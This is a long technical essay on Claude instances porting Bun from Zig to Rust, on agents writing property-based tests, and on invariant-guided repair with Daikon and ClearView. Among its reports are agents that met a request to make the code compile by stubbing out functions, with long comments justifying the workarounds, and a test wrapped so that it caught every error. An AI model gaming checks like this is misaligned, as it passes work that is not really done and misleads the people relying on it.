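A port, like a refactoring, should preserve behaviour, so Sumner asked for a mechanical, file-by-file translation that kept Bun's structure and left tidying for later. This reduced the number of decisions that could change behaviour and let people who knew the Zig code read the Rust code alongside it.

Before any translation, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Rust code often has to state a reference's lifetime, meaning how long the memory it points to stays valid. The Zig code did not record this, so Claude instances prepared a second document. They traced how Bun used every field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for each field. Two other instances reviewed each proposal, and Sumner read over both documents himself.

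Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. A problem still appeared about two minutes into the full run. The instances shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. He banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 instances on each, or about 64 at the peak.

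One instance wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Sumner calls this adversarial review. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, where they saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They also compared each translated file with the Zig original. Sumner compares separating the writer from the reviewers to human practice, where the person who wrote the code wants to merge it and so is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Separate sessions prevent a reviewer from adopting the writer's argument for a mistake. But all the instances ran the same model, so they could still share a misunderstanding of Zig or Rust.

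The last safeguard was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests are in TypeScript and call Bun from outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. When it first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner merged the port that day. He reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests.

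The tests ran on Bun's own test runner, which was part of the ported code. In GenProg's PHP experiments, a similar arrangement had let broken patches pass. Before merging, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

No tests were deleted, but some may have been edited. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old parser ran out of memory for nested calls. The Rust parser used less of that memory and could read the file, so the test failed. Sumner does not say whether the team changed the test or the parser.

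### A memory bug that the compiler accepted

One of the bugs that the reviewers caught was in the code that closes a pipe, a channel between Bun and another program that it has started. In simplified form, the Rust code was:

```rust
match output {
    Buffer(mut pipe) => {
        pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
    }
    // other cases
}
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`, a Rust type that owns a piece of memory and frees it automatically. The call to `close` passes the memory's address to libuv, a C library that handles input and output. libuv keeps the address until the next round of its event loop, when it finishes closing the pipe and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory.

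Rust frees the pipe's memory at the closing brace, where `pipe` goes out of scope. libuv then uses the freed memory, and `on_pipe_close` frees it a second time. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close)`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically and leaves that to `on_pipe_close`.

The error came from Rust's automatic release of memory at the end of a block, a feature meant to prevent such errors. The compiler accepted the faulty version because Rust does not track an address after a program has passed it to a C library. The translation also looked faithful, since the equivalent lines would have been correct in Zig, where nothing frees memory at the end of a block unless the programmer asks for it.

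Sumner shows three bugs that reviewers caught, all in code that compiled and looked plausible. He does not report how many bugs the reviewers missed or how often they raised false alarms, so the examples show that the method can work but not how well.

### Stubs that satisfied the compiler

The first full translation did not compile. After the team divided the code into about 100 separately compiled packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner had the instances work through them package by package.

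He had asked them to get all the packages to compile. Some did so by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and types but don't do what the original function did. They also wrote long comments justifying each workaround. A stub meets the literal request, much as a patch that deletes a feature can make a failing test pass.

Sumner gave the reviewers a new rule instead of correcting the stubs by hand. Under this rule, if a workaround needs a paragraph-long comment to justify it, the code is wrong and the writer must fix it. Reviewers can easily spot a comment that long. Sumner reports that the stubs and the long comments stopped within a few hours.

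A silent stub would get past this rule, and the tests would catch it only if they used the missing behaviour. At least one placeholder survived into the merged code, with a short comment that a later phase would supply the real value. That placeholder caused one of the regressions below.

### Regressions found after the merge

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four and gives the GitHub number of the fix or report for each, but not who found the fault or how. He does not discuss why the tests missed these faults, but the conditions that triggered each one suggest why.

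**A call that disappeared.** Bun's development server keeps a graph of source files so that it can update a web page when a programmer edits one. The Zig code added a file to this graph inside an assertion, and the port kept the call there:

```text
Zig:   assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its argument from release builds, which here removed the call that added the file. Debug builds worked, so tests on them could not reveal the fault. In release builds, live updating broke only in certain projects that used React, a library for building web pages, when an edited file became out of date, so a test would have needed to reproduce those conditions.

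UTF-16 text uses two bytes per unit. If a file had a stray byte at the end, the Zig code ignored it, but the Rust function that replaced this code panicked, which stopped the whole program. A single test using a file with an odd number of bytes would have caught this.

**A placeholder limit.** Bun stores long file names in a list that spills over into extra blocks. In Zig each extra block held 2,048 names, but the port used a temporary value of 64. The list starts with 8,192 places and can have 4,095 extra blocks, so its capacity fell from about 8.4 million names to

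8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

Some real projects exceeded that number, but a test suite made of small examples would not unless somebody had written a test for the limit. Reaching the limit also triggered an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, which tried to write one place past the end of a list. Rust checks for such writes, so the program panicked. The old release builds on macOS and Linux had no such check, but with the larger blocks, projects did not reach the limit.

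After the port to Rust, one Bun command displayed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. Bun's messages contain colour markers such as `<r>`, which resets the colour. The Zig code converted these markers during compilation, before it inserted any names into a message, but the Rust code converted them in the finished text. The command prints package names as clickable links, and each link ends in a backslash. When the Rust code converted the markers, that backslash was directly before the final `<r>`, so Bun misread the marker and left an `r` after the name. Only a test that compared the exact text sent to the terminal would have caught the error.

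More assertions on the same inputs would have missed at least the second and third faults, because exposing them took an input with a stray byte or a very large project. The reviewers missed all four, although they had the Zig code for comparison. A line-by-line translation is easier to review, but it also produces lines that look right because they match the original.

After the merge, Anthropic's security review tool examined the code in 11 rounds. The team also set up continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing with no reference to compare against mainly finds crashes. It could find a panic caused by a stray byte, if it covered that function, but it probably wouldn't detect an extra letter in a message.

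### From the merge to a stable release

The Rust version reached a stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, and after Sumner had announced and missed several dates. Sumner estimated that the model's use before the merge cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects to treating the port as finished in 11 days for that amount. On 27 July, Bun's automated account had 2,475 open change requests, and Anthropic employees were still working on the code. Lockwood suggests that the real cost might be approaching $800,000, but this assumes spending of $10,000 a day, for which he has no direct evidence.

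The port cannot account for all 14 weeks. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release also fixed over 2,900 issues, added many features and passed 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. But the port took 11 days to pass the tests, and the team did not think passing them was enough for a release.

The next version, released on 4 September, fixed 202 more issues. The release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), mark 15 of these issues as regressions introduced in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a function for deleting a directory and its contents raised an error instead. The notes do not specify which of the 15 came from the port. At least one probably did not, because it concerned how JavaScript arrays are converted to text. JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine inside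 Bun, normally handles that conversion, and the port did not translate it.

The 19 regressions known in July are therefore a minimum. Later counts combine the effects of the port and three months of new work, and some new faults clearly have causes other than the port. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released a day after 1.4.1, fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. Version 1.4.3, described by Sumner (2026) in *Bun v1.4.3*, fixed another 166 issues in October and added a TypeScript checker, ported from an existing one, that passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

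### Evidence from production use

Some companies used the port before the stable release. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program on his own computer. Claude Code's use of the port is good evidence that the functions it relies on work, but it uses only part of Bun.

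Prisma, a database company, had found a memory leak and a connection fault in the last Zig version of Bun. After Prisma's hosting service paused and resumed a program, Bun's pool of database connections still counted dead connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Prisma tested the Rust version against both faults, and one of its engineers told Sumner that it had handled them perfectly. Prisma then launched a public test of its hosting service on the Rust version.

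Rust's automatic release of memory could explain why a leak ended. But an exact translation would have kept the faulty connection count, so the correct count probably came from a deliberate fix or a change in behaviour that happened to help. Sumner also measured a leak in a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times. The program ended up using 6,745 MB with the last Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version. Somebody had tried to fix this leak in Zig, but the team was not confident enough in the fix to merge it.

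By the autumn, others relied on the stable version. Allam (2026) reports in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, had removed Node.js from its new Bun environment and was running both its customers' code and its own on Bun 1.4.4.

### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley created Zig, and his foundation received $60,000 a year from Bun until around the time of the acquisition. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he accepts that the port worked, which he had not expected, but disputes the reasons for it and the case for trusting the new code.

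Kelley's most important objection is that the Zig version had passed the same tests and still had the many bugs that Sumner complained about. He asks why those tests should be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. Part of the answer is that a port's tests need not find bugs that exist in both versions, but they do have to exercise every behaviour that the port might change. The 19 regressions show that Bun's tests did not. Sumner writes that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions.

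Whether the code was unreviewed depends on whether model instances count as reviewers. Two of them checked every line. Sumner read much of the code beside the Zig original and checked that the instances were catching real differences, but no person read all of it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by citing the written rules, the trial, the reviewers and the gradual progress from compiling to passing the whole test suite. It calls the result engineering with AI as a multiplier. These were sensible precautions, but the article does not show how many errors they let through.

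Kelley also argues that Sumner presents a false choice between strict style rules and a language that enforces them, because projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them. He cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, as a project that did this. Careful Zig projects show that Bun could have become more reliable without a port, but not that this would have been cheaper. Sumner thinks Bun's mixture of garbage-collected and manually managed memory makes it unusually hard to fix that way.

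Kelley questions whether Rust deserves the credit for making Bun faster and smaller. Sumner attributes the 2% to 5% gain in speed to optimisation across languages when the program's parts are joined together, and Kelley replies that Zig had long supported this too. He says the same of the work to make Bun smaller, and Sumner's own figures partly support him. The program shrank by 18 MB on Linux, but only 6.8 MB of that came from the initial port, and Sumner blames that excess on how Bun had used one of Zig's features.

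Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed Bun before the port. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed Bun's functions around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him in calls that it did no fuzzing. Neither gives dates, so both accounts could be true of different times.

Another critic, Piirainen, doubts in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the port delivered the promised memory safety, because so much of the new code is marked `unsafe`. This keyword allows operations that the Rust compiler cannot check, such as following an address from a C library. In July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks. Most were a single line, and some will remain as long as Bun uses C and C++ libraries. The compiler checks the other 96%, but the pipe bug shows that a mistake where Rust and C interact can look like ordinary code.

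### Ladybird's port, checked by identical output

Three months before the Bun port, the developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, used coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. According to *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026), they used a stricter test that required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

The part that Kling ported reads JavaScript source code, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine carries out. Kling compared the trees and bytecode from both versions, and they matched on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script they processed. He found no differences.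 Ladybird had made the Rust version the default on all platforms by the end of February (Ladybird, 2026).

This comparison covers the whole output, including details that no test author considered. In Bun, comparing the exact terminal text for that command would have exposed `oxfmtr`, even if no test mentioned package names. Kling's comparison is still limited to the scripts he tried, although real websites supply stranger inputs than most developers would invent.

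Ladybird's port was also much easier. It produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, with Kling directing the agents through hundreds of small prompts and asking different models to review the result. The same source code should always give the same bytecode, so any difference between the old and new bytecode is a fault. Much of what Bun does depends on networks, timing and other programs, so two correct runs can differ. Its bundler and parsers are more like Ladybird's port, since they turn text into other text or data, but Sumner describes no systematic comparison of their old and new output.

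Requiring identical output also rules out improvements. Kling's Rust code even copies how the C++ version assigned temporary storage, because a better method would have produced different bytecode. He plans to simplify the code once the team is ready to retire the old version. Bun's developers fixed bugs as they went, and by July at least 128 of those fixes made the Rust version behave differently from the last Zig release. Comparing outputs would have flagged these fixes along with the regressions.

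## Property-based testing by AI agents

Ladybird's developers could use the old version of their engine as the oracle, but checking a repair requires a different oracle. In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that must hold for all valid inputs, and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. The rule can be far simpler than the program. For example, a developer can require that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original without knowing what the compressed file should contain.

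### From a rule to a counterexample

Suppose the shop saves each order as a line of text, with a comma between the customer's name and the total:

```python
def encode(name, total):
    return name + "," + str(total)

def decode(line):
    name, total = line.split(",")
    return name, int(total)
```

With Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python, a test of these functions works in five steps:

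1. The developer states a rule. Here, decoding an encoded order must return the same name and total.
2. The developer describes the valid inputs. A name can be any text, and a total can be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. This description is the generator, which Hypothesis calls a strategy.
3. Hypothesis generates inputs, 100 by default, and runs the test on each.
4. One of the names contains a comma, such as `x7,Q`. The encoded line then splits into three parts instead of two, and `decode` raises an error.
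5. Hypothesis shrinks the failing input. It tries shorter and simpler versions and keeps those that still fail, until it reaches the name `,` with a total of 0.

The shrunken counterexample shows the developer that the comma causes the failure and the rest of the name doesn't matter.

The Hypothesis documentation recommends first trying round-trip rules, which check that decoding an encoded value returns the original, because they are easy to write and catch many faults. They cannot catch a mistake that the encoder and decoder share. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also pass, although they encode nothing.

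### Which discount patches each rule catches

For the shop's missing discount, one possible rule is that raising the total of a member's order never removes the discount. It doesn't mention 10% or 100, so a developer could write it without knowing the details of the offer. With the pricing function rewritten in Python, the test is:

```python
@st.composite
def two_totals(draw):
    smaller = draw(st.integers(0, 999))
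    larger = draw(st.integers(smaller + 1, 1000))
    return smaller, larger

@given(two_totals())
def test_discount_is_kept(pair):
    smaller, larger = pair
    if price(smaller, True) < smaller:
        assert price(larger, True) < larger
```

Patch C breaks this rule because it gives the discount only at exactly 200, so a member pays 180 for an order of 200 but the full 201 for an order of 201. The test detects this only if the smaller total is 200. If every total is equally likely, a test of 100 pairs will miss it about 90% of the time.

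Patch B, which starts the discount just above 100, keeps the rule for every pair, so no generator can expose it. The shop's original function keeps it too, since it has no discount to lose. Catching patch B takes a rule from the requirement itself: a member's order of 100 or more costs 90% of its total. Patch A satisfies both rules. The table shows how the other two fare in runs of 100 inputs, with percentages that assume equally likely totals:

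| Rule | Generator | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger order keeps the discount | Any two totals up to 1,000 | Never caught | Caught in about 10% of runs |
| A larger order keeps the discount | Smaller total is 50, 100, 150 or 200 | Never caught | Caught |
| Orders of 100 or more cost 90% | Any total up to 1,000 | Caught in about 10% of runs | Caught |
| Orders of 100 or more cost 90% | Any total from 100 to 1,000 | Caught | Caught |

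The last generator catches patch B because Hypothesis normally starts with the simplest value allowed, which here is exactly 100. It also departs from equal likelihood in other ways. Its *Changelog* mentions a feature that collects constants from source code, and patch C contains the number 200, so in practice Hypothesis may do better than 10%.

The `if` in the test also hides how rarely the assertion runs. For patch C, it runs only when the smaller total is 200, but every other pair still counts as a pass. The documentation warns against this and suggests `assume()`, which discards an unsuitable input and tries another. With `assume()` in place of the `if`, Hypothesis would discard nearly every pair. Since January 2026, it stops trying once it can conclude, at 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of inputs qualify. The developer would then know that the generator rarely produces suitable inputs,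 instead of seeing 100 passes in which the assertion never ran.

### An agent that tested 100 Python packages

Developers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests, largely because good rules are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent, Claude Opus 4.1 running in Claude Code. They instructed it to read a module and its documentation, propose rules, write Hypothesis tests and run them. The agent also had to decide whether each failure was the fault of the code or the test, and check that each passing test was meaningful. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that caught every error. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

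The instructions let the agent test only rules explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code used it. Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 packages: 15 from Python's standard library, 15 other well-known ones and 70 drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474.

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The reviewers agreed only weakly before they discussed their verdicts. They drew the sample from the 80% of reports that Claude had scored highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower.

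Ranking the reports helped the researchers find the valid ones. They used what they had learned to write a stricter scoring guide, and Claude gave 21 reports full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A developer who reads only the top-scoring reports would see few false alarms, though the same team wrote the guide and judged the results.

The researchers sent five reports to maintainers:

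| Package | Rule | What the agent found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are not negative | Some samples were negative | Fix merged |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | The pieces of a split dictionary add up to the original | The first piece came back every time | Fix merged |
| Tokenizers | A colour code has a valid format | The closing bracket was missing | Fix merged |
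| CloudFormation CLI Java plugin | Different inputs get different hashes | All lists got the same hash | Fix submitted |
| python-dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | Some dates were not Sundays | Intended behaviour |

The Easter report was a false alarm. The function can return dates in the older Julian calendar, and Python calculates their weekdays as if they were in the modern one. The report about `LookupDict`, a class in the Requests library built on Python's dictionary type, was also a false alarm. The agent expected it to behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had told a user in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

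The NumPy bug shows that a repair can satisfy a rule and still be wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, Anthropic, January 2026) reports that the agent's proposed fix was incorrect. The bug came from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and the researchers replaced the formula. A patch that only removed the minus sign from negative samples would have satisfied the agent's rule, but the samples would still have had the wrong magnitudes.

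The account also describes a second round with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten important packages. Three paid experts checked the most serious reports, at about an hour per bug, and the team dropped any report that one of them doubted. The first round's cost of $5.56 per report therefore leaves out the most expensive part of the work, deciding whether the rule was right.

### Planted bugs in PBT-Bench

Reviewing an agent's reports shows how many are false, but not how many bugs the agent missed. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured missed bugs by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, spread over 100 problems. A language model proposed the bugs and the researchers reviewed them. Each bug had to violate the library's documentation and go undetected by its existing tests. The agent received the documentation and the faulty library. A bug counted as found if at least one of the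 agent's tests failed on the faulty library and passed after the researchers removed only that bug.

Jing and colleagues designed the 365 bugs so that generic random inputs would almost never trigger them, but Hypothesis' default inputs often trigger some of those at the easiest of the three levels. Half of the bugs are at the middle level, where an input must meet several conditions at once. The hardest quarter appear only across a sequence of calls.

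Each model worked under two prompts. One asked for a test that fails on the faulty library and did not mention property-based testing. The other asked for Hypothesis tests of everything in the documentation and suggested kinds of rule to look for. The table shows the average share of bugs found:

| Model | Asked for a failing test | Asked for property tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
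| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The large gain for Opus 4.8 is weak evidence for property-based testing itself. Under the first prompt, Opus 4.8 found at least one bug in 97% of the problems, but it usually stopped there and wrote a median of two tests, compared with eight for Sonnet 4.6. A shorter prompt that asked for Hypothesis tests covering the documentation, without suggesting any kinds of rule, worked just as well for Opus 4.8. The request to cover everything may have caused the gain, but the experiment didn't separate that request from the use of Hypothesis. Qwen 3.6 Plus, a weaker model, did gain about 7 points from the suggested rules.

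Jing and colleagues examined 20 failures for each of the original eight models under each prompt. When the models wrote ordinary tests, 59% of the failures came from wrong expected results. With property tests that fell to 21%, and most failures came from the inputs instead:

- In 31%, the test used `assume()` to discard the very inputs that would have triggered the bug. Sonnet 4.6 tested code that mishandled duplicate values but told Hypothesis to skip any case where the two values were equal.
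- In another 31%, the generator covered the wrong range. DeepSeek V3.2 tested a cache's expiry times with arbitrary integers, which almost never landed on the second at which an entry expires.

In the shop example, a developer unsure whether "100 or more" includes 100 might write `assume(total != 100)` to avoid the question. The test would then skip totals of exactly 100, so even the rule from the requirement would not catch patch B.

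Other failures came from the oracle. One test Grok wrote under the first prompt checked a calendar library by reading its output back with the library's own faulty parser, so the fault could cancel out.

There were two bugs that no model found reliably. One was in bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, where updating one dictionary from another replaced its contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of default inputs trigger this bug once a test makes that kind of call, but the agents rarely wrote such a test, so more random inputs would help little. The other bug appears only when a configuration file splits one table into at least three sections with other tables in between.

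The models made different mistakes, so their tests complement each other. The best combination of model and prompt found 87% of the bugs in at least two of its three runs, and all 16 original combinations together found 99.5%. Models newer than Opus 4.8 may miss fewer bugs, but a generally stronger model is not necessarily better at this task, since Opus 4.8 did no better than the older Sonnet 4.6.

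### Wrong programs that satisfy a rule

A property test can pass on millions of inputs because its rule is too weak. Sorting a list is the usual teaching example, and three of the works discussed here use it as a short illustration rather than a finished test, with rules of different strength. The example in Anthropic's account requires only that the result be in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The example on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation also requires the result to contain the same set of values as the input, but a set holds each value only once, so a function that drops duplicates would pass. Jing and colleagues require each value to appear as many times in the result as in the input, which catches the faulty function in their example, a sort that loses repeated values.

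*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that looks for such gaps by writing wrong programs. One agent proposes a rule and must cite evidence for it, such as a line of documentation or a related function. A second agent writes the test. Once the test passes on the real code, a third agent tries to write a wrong version of the function that also passes. If it succeeds, PROBE strengthens the rule and tries again, up to three times.

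Patch B satisfies the rule that a larger order keeps the discount, but it still charges the wrong price at 100. This shows the developer that the rule doesn't specify where the discount starts. SWE-ABS and STING strengthened a benchmark's tests in much the same way.

One function in the evaluation, `mark_ends`, labels the first and last items of a sequence, and a planted bug made it label every item as last. A test written by a model working alone checked that the first item had its label and that the length was right, so it missed the bug. PROBE's rule caught it by requiring exactly two labels in total.

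Li and colleagues measured the strength of the tests by introducing 695 small faults (mutations) into 82 functions for which every tool had produced a passing test. With Qwen3-80B, PROBE's tests detected 78.0% of the faults, compared with 68.2% for the same model alone and 70.8% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code worked under a fixed budget, so it might have done better with more time. In a separate comparison, removing the wrong programs from PROBE lowered its score by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the model.

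Stronger rules carry more risk of being false. Three reviewers checked 20 tests from each of four tools and found no false rules in Claude Code's tests and one in PROBE's. The false rule was for a SymPy function documented as returning `<` if *a* < *b*. PROBE inferred that *x*<sup>2</sup> should count as less than *x*<sup>3</sup>, but the function compares broad classes of growth, and both powers belong to the same class. Twenty tests per tool are too few to show how large the risk is.

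Li and colleagues submitted 56 of PROBE's reports on 21 real libraries and standard modules, and maintainers confirmed 45 (80%). This rate is not comparable with the 56% that Maaz and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues submitted only reports that they could reproduce and understood to be errors. For five confirmed issues, the maintainers changed the documentation instead of the code to avoid disrupting existing users.

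### Asking for property tests by name

Developers who don't build a special system may just tell an agent to use property-based testing. In a September 2026 experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Rust implementations of the Zstandard compression format. The experimenter tried 30 sets of instructions naming various testing tools, techniques and guides, and ran each set 160 times across two effort settings. The experimenter then used hidden tests to determine which implementations were fully correct.

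None of the testing instructions helped much, and most led to worse results than giving no testing instructions. Agents told to use QuickCheck, the library that made property-based testing popular, did worse than average. Those told to use Proptest, a similar library for Rust, did somewhat better than agents given no testing instructions. So did those told only to use property-based testing, all of which used Proptest. The experimenter cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking.

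The agents' tests explain why the differences were small. Most agents wrote their usual tests and then added a few simple properties. Of the 160 runs with QuickCheck, 63 checked only one property. The inputs were often random bytes, which are almost never valid compressed data, so the tests mostly exercised the code that rejects bad files. Among the agents told to use fuzzing, only ten generated random inputs with a valid structure, and five of those ten found real bugs.

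An agent could anticipate a bug and still test for it with an input that couldn't reveal it. Zstandard writes some of its data in one direction and reads it in the other, and agents often got the order wrong. One agent identified this risk and wrote a test for it, but the test data read the same in both directions, so the faulty code passed.

The longer instructions in an official guide to Hegel, a library based on Hypothesis, raised costs by 26% to 41% without improving the results. Agents scored best with a few lines asking them to list likely mistakes, then choose inputs for which right and wrong code would give different answers. These instructions describe a good generator more directly than the name of a technique does, but the agents followed only part of them and the lead was small.

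### Rules inferred from faulty code

Jing and colleagues could tell their agents to trust the documentation, because they knew the planted bugs were in the code. A repair agent often has incomplete documentation or none, so it has to infer rules from the code it is supposed to fix.

An agent that read the shop's buggy pricing function might infer that members and non-members always pay the same. That rule holds on the old code for every input, so no generator would produce a counterexample. A test of the rule would accept a patch that changed nothing and reject patch A. PROBE's method would not help either, because it tests whether a rule is too weak, and this one is false. The rule would be correct for a refactoring of the same function, because a refactoring is supposed to preserve the function's behavior.

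## ClearView and repair guided by learned invariants

A tool can also learn rules, called invariants, by monitoring a running program. An invariant is a condition that should hold every time execution reaches a given point. ClearView, a system from 2009, used learned invariants to repair programs while they were running. Later researchers used learned invariants to judge patches.

### How Daikon learns invariants

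The best-known tool for learning invariants is Daikon, which starts from a list of simple forms that a condition can take. Examples in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) include a variable never changing, never being zero or staying within a range. Daikon fills in these forms with the program's own variables and checks each condition against the values it records as the program runs. It discards any condition that a run violates and reports the rest.

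Suppose Daikon watches four orders go through the shop's buggy pricing function, which gives no discount:

| Run | `total` | `member` | `result` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | yes | 60 |
| 2 | 250 | no | 250 |
| 3 | 140 | yes | 140 |
| 4 | 80 | no | 80 |

Six of the many conditions it might try are:

| Condition | First run that breaks it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `result < total` | 1 | Discarded |
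| `total == 60` | 2 | Discarded |
| `member` is always yes | 2 | Discarded |
| `total >= 60` | None | Kept |
| `result == total` | None | Kept |
| `result <= total` | None | Kept |

The condition `total >= 60` holds only because none of these four runs had a smaller order. Customers can place smaller orders, and Daikon would drop the condition after one such run. More runs would not remove `result == total`, because the buggy function always satisfies it. The member in run 3 should have paid 126, but the program didn't crash and nobody complained, so Daikon treats the run as normal and infers an invariant that describes the buggy behavior.

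Daikon tries to limit coincidental invariants by keeping only conditions that are statistically likely to hold in future, based on the runs it has observed. Four runs would rarely be enough to show that. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues, 2019) reports that Daikon and similar tools still have high rates of false positives.

### Repairing a program while it runs

ClearView works on compiled Windows programs and doesn't need their source code. Its invariants therefore describe values in the processor's registers and in memory, not named variables. Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, describe how it builds a repair:

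1. ClearView runs Daikon while people use the program normally.
2. Monitors watch for two kinds of failure: a write outside a block of memory, and a jump to an address where the program should never go, which is how an attacker's code usually starts. When a monitor detects a failure, it stops the program and reports the location.
3. ClearView adds temporary checks of the invariants near that location and waits for two more failures. The best suspects are invariants that broke at the last check before each failure and held at every other check.
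4. It generates patches that restore a suspect invariant whenever it breaks. If a position in a buffer should be at least 0, the patch changes a negative position to 0. If a call should go to one of the functions seen during learning, the patch can call one of those, skip the call or leave the enclosing function early.
5. It tries the patches one at a time. A patch provisionally succeeds if the program then runs for ten seconds without a failure or a crash.

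ClearView scores each patch as (*s* − *f*) + *b*, where *s* counts its successes, *f* counts its failures and *b* is a bonus for a patch that has never failed. It keeps the highest-scoring patch in place and continues monitoring, so it can replace a patch that later causes a crash. An attack has to occur at least four times before the program survives it: once to reveal the failure, twice for the temporary checks and once with a patch in place.

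The third step removes most accidental invariants, because the repair doesn't use conditions that hold during the failures. A patch also does nothing while its invariant holds, which limits the damage it can do in ordinary use.

### Ten attacks on Firefox

In February 2008 a company hired by DARPA spent four days attacking a group of computers on which ClearView protected Firefox 1.0.0. The company's red team of eleven engineers had ClearView's source code, its tests and the developers' notes on its weaknesses. They targeted ten defects in Firefox with web pages that made the unprotected browser run an attacker's code.

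ClearView blocked all ten attacks by stopping Firefox in time. For seven of them, it also found patches that let Firefox survive the attack and display other pages. Perkins and colleagues later obtained patches for two more, one by having ClearView search further up the chain of function calls and the other by giving it more web pages to learn from. The last defect would have required an invariant that compares the sum of several lengths with another length, a form that Daikon did not try.

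ClearView took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack to a working patch for the nine defects it could patch. Developers at the time took an average of 28 days to fix such a defect and distribute the fix. The red team also loaded 57 ordinary web pages and saw no difference between the patched and unpatched browsers. None of these pages caused ClearView to apply a patch by mistake.

Protection made Firefox three times slower at loading pages, and learning made it over 300 times slower. To prepare for the exercise, ClearView's developers had it learn from only twelve pages, and only in parts of Firefox related to known vulnerabilities. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well ClearView handles attacks on parts of a program that nobody suspects are vulnerable.

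### Why restoring a condition can give a wrong result

Four of the repairs, set beside what Firefox's developers did about the same defects, show what ClearView was and wasn't trying to do:

| Problem | ClearView's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| The length of a string is negative | Sets the length to 1 | Reports an error and does not copy the string |
| A position in an array is negative | Sets the position to 0 | Corrects the condition that led to the negative position |
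| The data is too long for its buffer | Copies only as much as fits | Allocates a larger buffer and copies everything |
| A position in an image buffer is negative | Sets the position to 0 | Removes the image feature |

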